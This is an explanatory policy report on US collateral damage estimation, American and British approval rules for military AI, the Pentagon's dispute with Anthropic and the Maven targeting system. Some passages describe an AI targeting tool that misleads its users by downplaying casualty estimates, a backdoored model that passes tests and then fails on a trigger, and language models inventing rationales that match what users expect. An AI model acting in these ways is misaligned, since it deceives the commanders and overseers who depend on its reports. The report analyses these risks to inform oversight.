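Some targets go to level 5 whatever the circles show, including "dual-use" targets, such as a power station that supplies both an army and a town. The analyst must count the civilians inside a dual-use target as casualties.

A low result can still leave some risk. For the first three levels, the limit is a 10 percent chance of a serious wound to someone standing in the open in a summer-weight uniform. If 20 people stood just outside the circle, each with a risk just under that limit, almost two of them would be seriously wounded on average, though the estimate would show no casualties. In practice the risk would usually be lower, because most bombs land closer to the aimpoint than the radius allows for.

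Planners can also reduce the danger by moving the aimpoint, taking account of walls that would shield civilians, or recommending a direction of attack, since most fragments fly forward. They can set a shell to burst in the air, which spares buildings but is more dangerous to people outdoors. These measures can make the mission harder. A pilot who must attack from the north may have to fly over enemy air defences, and a bomb set to explode underground may leave the target standing.

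### From the estimate to the approving officer

At level 5 the analyst uses this formula for each affected building:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

For buildings around the target, the casualty factor is 1.0 if any part of the building is in the inner half of the circle, and 0.25 if it is only in the outer half. The analyst adds up the results separately for day, night and special events such as religious holidays, then rounds each total up.

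Under the 2015 instruction, the analyst compares these totals with a casualty cut-off value in the operation's rules of engagement. If any total is at or below the cut-off, the result is "5 Low", and the strike may go ahead only at the corresponding time. If every total is above it, the result is "5 High", and the strike needs the approval of the Defense Secretary or the President, unless orders have delegated that power.

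The instruction has no table showing which ranks can approve strikes with lower estimates. According to the Joint Staff's briefing slides, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), the rules of engagement authorize officers to approve strikes depending on the estimate and the type of target. In Afghanistan, the applicable rules also depended on whether the aircraft was American.

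The numbers in this example are all invented. An enemy keeps rockets in a small storehouse in a town, and planners propose a guided bomb with a delay fuse. An apartment block stands 12 metres from the aimpoint and a shop 22 metres away. The radius of the circle around the aimpoint shrinks from 400 metres at level 1 to 250 at level 2, 60 at level 3 and 30 at level 4. Both buildings are still partly inside the circle, so the analyst goes on to level 5.

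| | Apartment block | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Total floor area | 14,400 sq ft | 2,000 sq ft |
| Share inside the circle | 50% | 50% |
| Affected floor area | 7,200 sq ft | 1,000 sq ft |
| People per 1,000 sq ft by day | 1 | 8 |
| People per 1,000 sq ft by night | 3 | 0 |
| Casualty factor | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Estimate by day | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| Estimate by night | 21.6 | 0 |

The daytime total is 9.2, which the analyst rounds up to 10. The night-time total rounds up to 22. Suppose the cut-off is 15, and the rules let a colonel approve strikes that end at level 4 or below and a two-star general approve a "5 Low". The general may then approve this strike with the restriction "Day attack only". A night attack would have to go to the Defense Secretary.

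The approval level can depend on a single entry in the population table. If displaced families have moved into the block and raised its daytime density from one person per 1,000 square feet to three, the daytime estimate rises to 24 and the general can no longer approve the strike. Under the instruction, analysts are to use current observations instead of the table if they are better, but they can do this only if someone has noticed the families.

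Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the Chairman on human rights until that year, objected that commanders need such a number to force a discussion of how many civilian casualties are acceptable.

### Who accredits the data and certifies the analysts

The weapons tables come from the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, an organisation under the armed services' logistics commands. It draws on weapons tests, combat observations and physics-based computer models. It also accredits the software that analysts use to estimate how much walls would shield civilians. The commands get population figures from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The first edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation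 Methodology* (2009) authorised two computer programs for producing estimates and made the Joint Staff's targeting office responsible for keeping software, training and policy consistent with one another.

The 2009 briefing outlines a 40-hour course for analysts. It includes eight hours of practical exercises, four hours on the software and a four-hour examination. By 2015 students had to pass two examinations, one on applying the method and one on policy. A graduate of an accredited course is "qualified" but may not yet produce estimates for real operations. For that, the graduate's own command must certify that he or she can use the local software and has made accurate estimates under a certified analyst's supervision. Analysts who support a regional command must also learn its rules of engagement. An analyst who does no estimates for 12 months has to recertify. (The two terms can confuse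 readers of older documents, because the 2015 edition swapped their meanings.)

This scheme is more demanding than the one for Patriot crews, whose certification rested on rehearsed drills. Still, "accurate" appears to mean that the analyst has applied the tables correctly. The certification rules do not require anyone to compare an analyst's past estimates with the number of people the strikes hurt.

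The Joint Chiefs of Staff also require a unit to have certified analysts, working procedures, a concept of operations, current imagery and supporting intelligence before it can produce estimates. When time is short, a forward observer or an aircrew can make a "field" estimate, usually by voice. The instruction describes this as a degraded mode with more risk. Someone in the approval chain must still be a certified analyst.

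### Assumptions and exclusions

The analyst must brief the commander on the assumptions behind an estimate. Many of them are in the tables:

- **Population.** The number of people in a building depends on its function and the time of day. A table for one region may be wrong for a particular street.
- **Building type.** If nobody can tell how a building is constructed, the analyst uses an average value, and a flimsy house may be weaker than that.
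- **Ground.** The tables assume soft soil and rolling terrain. Fragments can be dangerous at much greater distances on flat, open ground.
- **Imagery.** Pictures should be no more than 90 days old, though a commander can extend this to 180 days if nothing suggests that the area has changed.

The method also assumes that weapons work as designed. It leaves out people whose presence nobody could reasonably predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers, though analysts must allow for predictable crowds such as rush-hour traffic. Tank guns, machine guns and aircraft guns of up to 105 mm need no estimate.

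Collateral damage estimates also exclude secondary explosions. In the example of the rocket store, the estimate of ten casualties covers the bomb but not the rockets, which might do far more damage. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul brought down a building and killed at least 105 civilians. US investigators attributed the collapse to explosives that Islamic State fighters had put there, but some residents disputed this.

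### The dispute over accuracy

The Joint Staff's 2009 briefing claimed that no nation had ever done so much to reduce the likelihood of civilian casualties. Gregory McNeal, a law professor at Pepperdine University, gave the best-known defence of the method in *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*. He found that it greatly reduces harm when the military follows it, but that combat does not always allow this. He also relayed a figure that fewer than 1 percent of the pre-planned operations that followed the process had caused collateral damage. Of the cases that did, he attributed 70 percent to failure to identify the target, 22 percent to weapon malfunctions, and 8 percent to a deliberate judgement that the military advantage outweighed the harm.

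Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal reached a very different result in *The Uncounted*, which The New York Times Magazine published in 2017. They visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. In the areas they surveyed, one in five strikes by the US-led coalition had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. In about half of those deadly strikes, they could find no Islamic State target nearby.

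The two figures cover different strikes. McNeal's is for pre-planned operations in which the staff completed the process, while Khan and Gopal counted coalition strikes however the military had planned them. The counting methods also differed. A military that examines its strikes mainly from the air will miss people under a collapsed roof, whereas Khan and Gopal interviewed survivors and neighbours. But their survey covered only a few areas, and witnesses can be wrong about which air force dropped a bomb.

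Misidentified targets probably explain much of the remaining gap. Suppose the rocket store is really a bakery with 20 people inside. The daytime estimate is still ten, because the analyst counts nobody in a target that planners believe to be purely military. The strike can kill the people in the bakery even if every step of the calculation is correct. Analysts check that somebody has identified the target, but they do not repeat the identification. The 2015 edition reworded the first question of the analysis to make this division clearer, and a footnote says that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. A separate manual, described in Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, covers how the military chooses and validates targets.

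Later evidence supports this explanation. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) reports that the US military has admitted that inaccurate or incomplete information led to several operations that may have killed civilians.

So the method may be fairly good at predicting what a bomb will do around a correctly identified target, even if American strikes kill many more civilians than the official figures suggest. Testing the predictions would require comparing estimated and actual casualties strike by strike. A proposal in Defense Daily calls for recalibrating the model if its estimates prove systematically too high or too low. Recalibration would also help commanders, because estimates that are too high can stop them from making lawful strikes. The Pentagon replies that the process is rigorous and that it already updates the method with analysis of weapons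 and strikes.

### What the estimate does for a commander in law

The estimate helps a commander with two of the legal precautions in attack: choosing weapons and tactics, and judging whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Its written record shows which weapons and fuses the staff considered and how many casualties the commander expected. If a bomb malfunctions and kills 30 people, a careful estimate of 10 would be strong evidence that the commander had acted reasonably.

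Whether the harm is excessive depends on what the attack would achieve, which the cut-off value does not take into account. Ten casualties may be within the limit and still be far too many for one damaged truck, while twenty-two might be lawful if the rockets are about to hit a crowded city. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the method neither adds to nor reduces anyone's obligations under the law of war, and that commanders must weigh the estimate with other factors. CICDE (2014), published by the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, similarly presents its method as a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework".

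An estimate also cannot excuse a failure to verify the target. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* points out that some checks may not be feasible, for example because a drone is needed more urgently elsewhere. But a commander who has good reason to think that the rocket store is a bakery cannot rely on a correct calculation about the apartment block next door. If a drone operator reports a school bus stopping outside after the general has approved the strike, the estimate is out of date and the commander has to reconsider the attack.

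The record can also be used against the commander. If the file contains an analyst's warning that the images are five months old and that families have been moving into the district, the commander will find it hard to claim later that nobody could have known civilians were there.

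## American and British rules for approving military AI

Collateral damage estimation has its own scheme, with accredited tables and certified analysts, but most military AI comes under more general rules. In the United States, the strictest of these apply to weapons that can choose their own targets, so they usually do not cover a program that suggests targets to an officer. The British rules cover AI throughout defence and become stricter as the risk rises.

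### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that its guidelines were meant to make "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. The causes it lists include human error, coding mistakes, degraded communications and enemy hacking.

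Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on the tank a pilot has chosen is semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it recognises is autonomous.

Designers must build both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The rule does not require a person to approve every shot. The captain of an Aegis ship who switches on an automatic firing rule is exercising judgement about when the ship will fire, perhaps hours before a missile appears. Whether that is enough depends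 on the weapon, the surroundings and the consequences of a mistake.

The weapon must also go through verification and validation, followed by realistic tests, including operational tests in which military users try it in conditions close to combat. The results have to give sufficient confidence that it will:

- work as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures;
- complete an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more input;
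- be robust enough to keep failures rare and limit their consequences.

The requirement about time and area makes part of the commander's intent testable. If a commander wants a drone to search one valley for twenty minutes, testers can check whether it ever attacks outside the valley or after the twenty minutes are up.

Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Before formal development starts, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research chief's place. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need, though not the legal review of the weapon. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review altogether:

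- semi-autonomous weapons;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, with a person supervising;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exemption for defending bases and ships fits Aegis and Patriot in their usual roles. Both systems would still need testing, but this directive would not require a senior official to approve them, even though Patriot is one of the few systems whose automatic classifications are known to have led to the deaths of friendly aircrew.

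The Pentagon revised its directive on autonomy in weapon systems in January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (ASDNews, 2023) reports that the core stayed the same and attributes the update to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment. Michael Horowitz, who directed the responsible policy office, told Breaking Defense that one aim was clearer language, so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would read the directive the same way (*DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*). The revision also tied the policy to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. A weapon that has passed senior review now needs another if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially.

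Outsiders can say little about how well the review works. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

### Why a tool that recommends targets falls outside the directive

The directive requires senior officials to approve a drone twice if it uses software to find mobile rocket launchers in aerial images and attacks whatever the software finds. It does not cover a list of locations that the same software sends from a server to a headquarters, where an officer picks one and orders an aircraft to bomb it. The software may make the same mistakes in both cases. An officer who receives 80 locations an hour has 45 seconds for each.

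In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways blame this gap on the false presumption that such tools preserve human judgement because they only shape the use of force and do not carry it out. They argue that the system narrows the officer's choices before the officer sees them. They say a tool built on a large general-purpose model could mislead its users in several ways. It might learn to favour low-value targets because these are easier to confirm, or play down a collateral damage estimate that would complicate the mission. An enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaved normally in tests and failed when a particular trigger appeared. Researchers have seen these technical failures in experiments, which is weaker evidence than failures in military operations would be.

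The directive mentions software that detects targets and points them out to an operator, but only as a function of a semi-autonomous weapon. A separate program that serves a whole headquarters is not part of any particular weapon. Even if lawyers read the definition broadly enough to include it, the program would have to meet testing requirements but would not need senior review, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt.

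Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore want the Pentagon to extend the directive. Under their proposal, one named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process. Tools would keep logs and a readable record of their reasoning, and lawyers would review the tools as a means or method of warfare. They also call for more testing, purchasing standards for reliability, and training for both operators and the commanders who rely on the tools.

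One argument against a new layer of approval is that existing rules already cover these tools. A commander must take feasible precautions whether a target report comes from a program or a scout. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the ordinary rules of engagement constrain the use of AI, although Directive 3000.09 contains no specific testing protocols for it. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles also apply to AI outside weapons, and in December 2024 the department issued a manual on operational tests of AI-enabled systems. The scope of a broader directive might also be hard to limit. Headquarters use software to translate intercepts, sort images and draw maps, any of which can influence a strike, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials cannot review it all.

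These are good reasons not to apply the weapons procedure unchanged. But the duty to take precautions falls on the commander at the moment of attack, when it is too late to test the tool. General testing rules can produce the evidence beforehand if somebody enforces them and passes on the results, but they don't keep a tool out of use until a named senior official has read the evidence and signed an approval. A narrower rule could require this only for tools that nominate targets or estimate civilian harm.

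### Faster fielding and fewer testers

The argument that existing testing rules are enough weakened in 2025 and 2026. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 to about 46 and ended its contractor support, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. The office oversees realistic testing of major systems and reports on it to Congress. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The armed services' own test organisations continue testing, but they belong to the services that want the equipment.

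In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025. It sets a target of putting the newest commercial models into military use within 30 days of their public release. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive the Pentagon's own requirements, but not statutory ones. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible barriers. Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is now more dangerous than fielding imperfectly aligned systems, meaning systems that do not reliably do what their users intend.

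The argument for fielding new models quickly is that an analyst with an outdated model may miss a missile launcher that a newer one would have found, and that testing takes time an enemy may use. But a test result applies only to the version tested. If a thorough evaluation takes 60 days and the supplier's new model must be in use within 30, the commander will work for at least a month with a model whose evaluation is unfinished. The new model may well be better on average but worse at the one task the headquarters depends on, such as telling a rocket launcher from a crane.

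In its unpublished April revision of the targeting doctrine, the Joint Staff considered going beyond AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. NDTV reported that, in the new chapter on the future, the Joint Staff wrote that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warned that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and called for unambiguous ethical guidelines but did not supply them. The Joint Staff said the revision took several years and pointed to its new material on reducing civilian harm.

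A chapter on the future does not authorise anyone to field such systems today. If they arrive, the boundary in Directive 3000.09 will matter even more, because a tool that starts an action which a person can only stop is much closer to a supervised autonomous weapon than to a tool that only gives advice. Outsiders cannot check where the Joint Staff places the boundary, because only the 2018 edition of the doctrine is public.

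### NSPM-11 and the revision of Directive 3000.09

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Two of its four policy "pillars", assurance and accountability, are relevant to what a commander can rely on.

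Under the assurance clause, agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that it complies with the law and government policy. They must test, evaluate, verify and validate it. The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions", so the concept of operations must state those conditions before anyone can call a tool reliable. Robustness is more demanding because it includes maintaining a level of performance outside the intended conditions.

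Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House was evidently most concerned that a supplier might switch off a tool during an operation. The rule on modifications could also help certification, because it gives the government a chance to retest a model before the supplier's changes take effect.

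The accountability clause is narrow and mainly concerns the rights of Americans. It prohibits using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and it makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for meeting these obligations. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* also summarises the commanders' duty as one about privacy and civil liberties. Foreign civilians near a target are protected instead by the law of war, which the assurance clause includes only through its general reference to applicable law. The memorandum also creates no right enforceable in court against the government.

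Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. According to NOTUS, the timing worried congressional Democrats, who suspected that the administration wanted to weaken safety protocols and human input. A revision could also fix existing problems. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what an "autonomous weapon" is.

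The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by late November 2026, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have issued a new one without making it public, as the Joint Staff did with the targeting doctrine. A separate deadline, for standard methods of testing and validating national security AI, passed on 3 October. The agencies were to submit these methods for review at suitable levels of classification, and they have to publish them only "where appropriate".

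### What Congress has enacted

Congress has so far required oversight of the Pentagon's rules but left their content largely to the Pentagon. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, the Secretary of Defense must tell the defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. The act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a team to assess the Pentagon's AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain that the team will develop a standard assessment framework, and they want more money for testing in the meantime.

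The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026, in its draft of the 2027 act. According to the Arms Control Association, the text covers both autonomous weapons and military AI and would write the directive's review process into law, so the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. Systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, include a fail-safe for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Commanders could learn from it, for example, that a tool had mistaken cranes for launchers elsewhere, before their own units made the same mistake.

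The committee wants the operational test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon proposes to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

None of this was law by the end of November. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported after Thanksgiving that House and Senate committee leaders were still negotiating the final bill. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* had urged them to include robust safeguards. If the provisions fail this time, they may return soon. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) names Senator Jack Reed as next in line to chair the Senate committee. Reed co-sponsored the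 bill on which the committee based most of its text.

### Anthropic and a supplier's limits on its own product

A supplier often knows more than its customers about where a product fails. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was partly about what happens when a supplier acts on that knowledge.

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government, and in September it insisted on access for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company opposed domestic surveillance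 as a violation of rights, and autonomous weapons because, it said, AI was not yet reliable enough. In March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which shut it out of defence work.

The Pentagon also argued that a commander cannot be sure a model will work when needed if the company that makes it can train it to refuse certain tasks. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority noted that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at threats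 such as foreign sabotage, not at an American company that openly builds in safety limits.

A federal judge in California had ruled for Anthropic in August on the designation under the other law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to reconsider the September ruling. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the full court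 acts.

The judges ruled on a limit that the company wanted in the contract and could enforce through training, and did not have to decide whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon. A supplier can still publish a warning that its product is unsuitable for a certain use, and the warning may have legal weight. A commander who knew of the warning but still used the product that way would need good test results to show that the decision was reasonable. But suppliers may become more reluctant to publish such warnings if they fear losing government work. NSPM-11 adds to this pressure by directing agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year.

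A supplier's claims about its model are also no substitute for a certificate. The company may exaggerate a danger to protect its reputation or play one down to win a sale, and it may never see the classified data its model will use. An independent tester should examine its warnings as evidence, but the Pentagon has been cutting the office best placed to do so.

### JSP 936

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. A JSP, or joint service publication, contains rules that the ministry's staff and the armed forces must follow. This one puts into practice the ethical principles for AI that the ministry adopted in 2022, including human responsibility, users' understanding of the system, and reliability.

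The rules apply to AI throughout defence, both in offices and on operations, and to products the ministry buys or builds. They therefore cover a tool that recommends targets, whether or not it counts as a weapon.

Each major defence organisation, such as the Army or the Royal Air Force, must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for the organisation's compliance. Project teams assess the ethical risk of their plans, and the level of risk determines who can approve them. A program that forecasts demand for spare parts can get approval at a low level of the organisation. One that nominates people or buildings for attack should receive a much higher risk rating, and the most serious cases go to the ministry's central leadership and potentially to ministers. This resembles American collateral damage estimation, where a strike with a higher estimate needs approval from a more senior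 officer.

The team must support its request with evidence gathered over the system's life. This includes the intended use, the origin and quality of the data, the results of verification and validation, and the role people will play. The team must also address safety and legal requirements and plan how to monitor the system in service.

The British rules are closer than the American ones to what a commander needs, but they have weaknesses. The first risk rating comes from a team that wants its project to go ahead, and the senior officer belongs to the same organisation. An optimistic early rating can keep the case from reaching anyone more sceptical. The ministry can also change the rules without asking Parliament. Finally, a brigade commander cannot tell from a project's approval whether tonight's images are good enough for the tool, unless somebody turns the evidence into limits the brigade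 can check.

### Who signs, and when approval lapses

| | US weapon that selects its own targets | US tool that recommends targets | British military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Directive 3000.09 | General law, ethics and testing rules | JSP 936 |
| Who signs | Three senior officials, before development and again before fielding, unless the weapon is exempt | Depends on the programme, with no senior review under 3000.09 | Depends on the level of ethical risk, up to the top of the ministry |
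| On what evidence | Verification, validation, realistic tests and a legal review | Whatever tests the programme requires and nobody has waived | Risk assessment, data records, verification, validation and a monitoring plan |
| What reopens the approval | A substantial change in algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings | Depends on the programme | Significant changes, or problems found by monitoring |

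Under both JSP 936 and Directive 3000.09, approval generally lasts until something important changes rather than until a fixed date, so somebody has to notice the change and decide that it is important. By contrast, under the American rules for collateral damage analysts, certification lapses automatically after 12 months without practice.

In September 2026, Hegseth introduced time limits in another field, in a memorandum on defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, when tests show low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and commanders must weigh the danger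 of delay alongside the danger of using the equipment.

Something similar could suit decision tools, because a commander facing an attack may reasonably prefer a partly tested tool to none. An interim approval would also reflect thin evidence more accurately than a full certificate, provided that users are told its conditions. But an expiry date alone would be a poor safeguard for software that changes quickly. If a supplier released a new model every month and the Pentagon met its 30-day target each time, a six-month approval would remain in force for about five months after the tested version had been replaced. The approval would have to name that version and lapse when the supplier replaced it.

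## Maven Smart System: qualifying the people and units that use it

Maven Smart System is the best-known American example of the tools that Directive 3000.09 mostly doesn't cover. It finds possible targets and suggests ways to strike them, and people then decide. The data company Palantir supplies it, and US forces have used it in combat, including in the 2026 Iran war. Because no senior review is required, much depends on how well each unit's people can use such tools.

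### From sensor data to a fire order

Before Maven, analysts often had to consult several disconnected systems, and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank. Maven puts the data on one map. A strike goes roughly like this:

1. The system collects data from drones, satellites, radars, intercepted signals and reports on friendly forces. In 2024 US Central Command drew on 179 sources.
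2. Computer-vision models, which have learned from example images to recognise objects, search the pictures and put a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst reviews the box and, if satisfied, passes the target to the next stage.
4. An algorithm ranks the aircraft or guns that could attack it, by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. A user picks one.
5. The request goes up the chain of command. Once a person approves it, the system can send the target and the fire order directly to the Army's artillery control software.
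6. Analysts use the same map to assess the damage.

An analyst has the best chance of catching a mislabelled truck at the third step. In a public demonstration in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described this step as three mouse clicks. "Magically, it becomes a detection," he said, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Analysts may take much longer in a real operation, but in the workflow he showed, that is their choice.

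Maven also includes tools that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Users can ask questions about their own documents, set up assistants and build new functions without writing code. This makes testing harder, because a unit may be relying on an assistant that one of its own officers built recently. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude has powered these tools. Because the Pentagon has blacklisted Anthropic, Palantir has to replace Claude, and users will have to learn what errors the replacement makes.

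### Growth from one corps to every command

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage, because its drones recorded far more video than people could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over.

The present system grew out of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, run by the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the first test, in August 2020, did not go especially well. Soldiers and programmers then improved the software together in 90-day cycles. Each exercise started with simulations and built up to live fire at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Few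 of the units that received Maven later probably worked so closely with its programmers.

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a contract with Palantir for Maven worth up to $480 million, initially covering five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations around the world. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later, and that every combatant command was using the system by March 2026. NATO members took part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023, and in 2025 the alliance bought its own version of Maven for the command that runs its operations. Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, but that figure assumes the number kept doubling every six months, as Palantir claimed.

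On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. He wrote that this would ensure rigorous testing and clear accountability, but he let the research office adjust the timetable if a step would delay delivery to troops. His memo also moved the job of "authorizing official" to that office. In the Pentagon, an authorizing official accepts the security risk of running a system on military networks. A system can be secure against hackers and still misidentify targets, for example by mistaking a bus for a missile launcher.

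### What the performance figures measure

The most quoted figure comes from Probasco, a former Navy officer at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. She found that the corps' targeting cell of about 20 people could match the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that the US military used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date this result to 2022. The comparison is of efficiency, between an exercise and a war. It does not show that the 20 people made as few mistakes as the 2,000, and a smaller staff has fewer people who might notice mistakes.

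Two other claims are also about speed, and neither came with an error rate. In August 2024 an officer said that a "target pass" in the exercises now took less than a minute, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran part of the program, told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster.

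Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject targets. If 20 people shared this work equally and decided alone, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If two of them had to examine every target, each would have 36 seconds per target.

The newest public figures on Maven's accuracy appear to be those Bloomberg reported in early 2024. Soldiers in the corps identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. The software has changed a great deal since then. CSIS still concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement, which may be true, but nobody outside the military can check it.

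A commander would also need to know how often the software raises false alarms. Suppose images of a district show 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them rocket launchers. If the software finds 90 of the launchers and mislabels 1 percent of the other vehicles as launchers, it will report 90 launchers and 99 harmless vehicles. More than half of its detections will be wrong, even though a 90 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false alarm rate both sound good.

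### CSET's framework for commanders

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that, before using a decision-support system, commanders examine its scope, its data, and how people and software work together.

Scope means the tasks and settings the system is suited to. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The paper is also more sceptical of software that predicts what people will do than of software that predicts where a missile will land, because missiles follow known physical laws.

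The data can be wrong in ways that do not show on a map. A friendly unit with a broken radio may appear in the wrong place or not at all, and an enemy may feed the sensors false information. Data on rare events, such as uprisings, are scarce.

The authors warn that language models can generate made-up reasons for their recommendations. These reasons tend to match what the user already expects, and experiments have shown that they can make people more willing to accept a wrong answer.

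CSET makes five proposals for managing these risks. They can be illustrated with a brigade that uses Maven to look for rocket launchers around a town.

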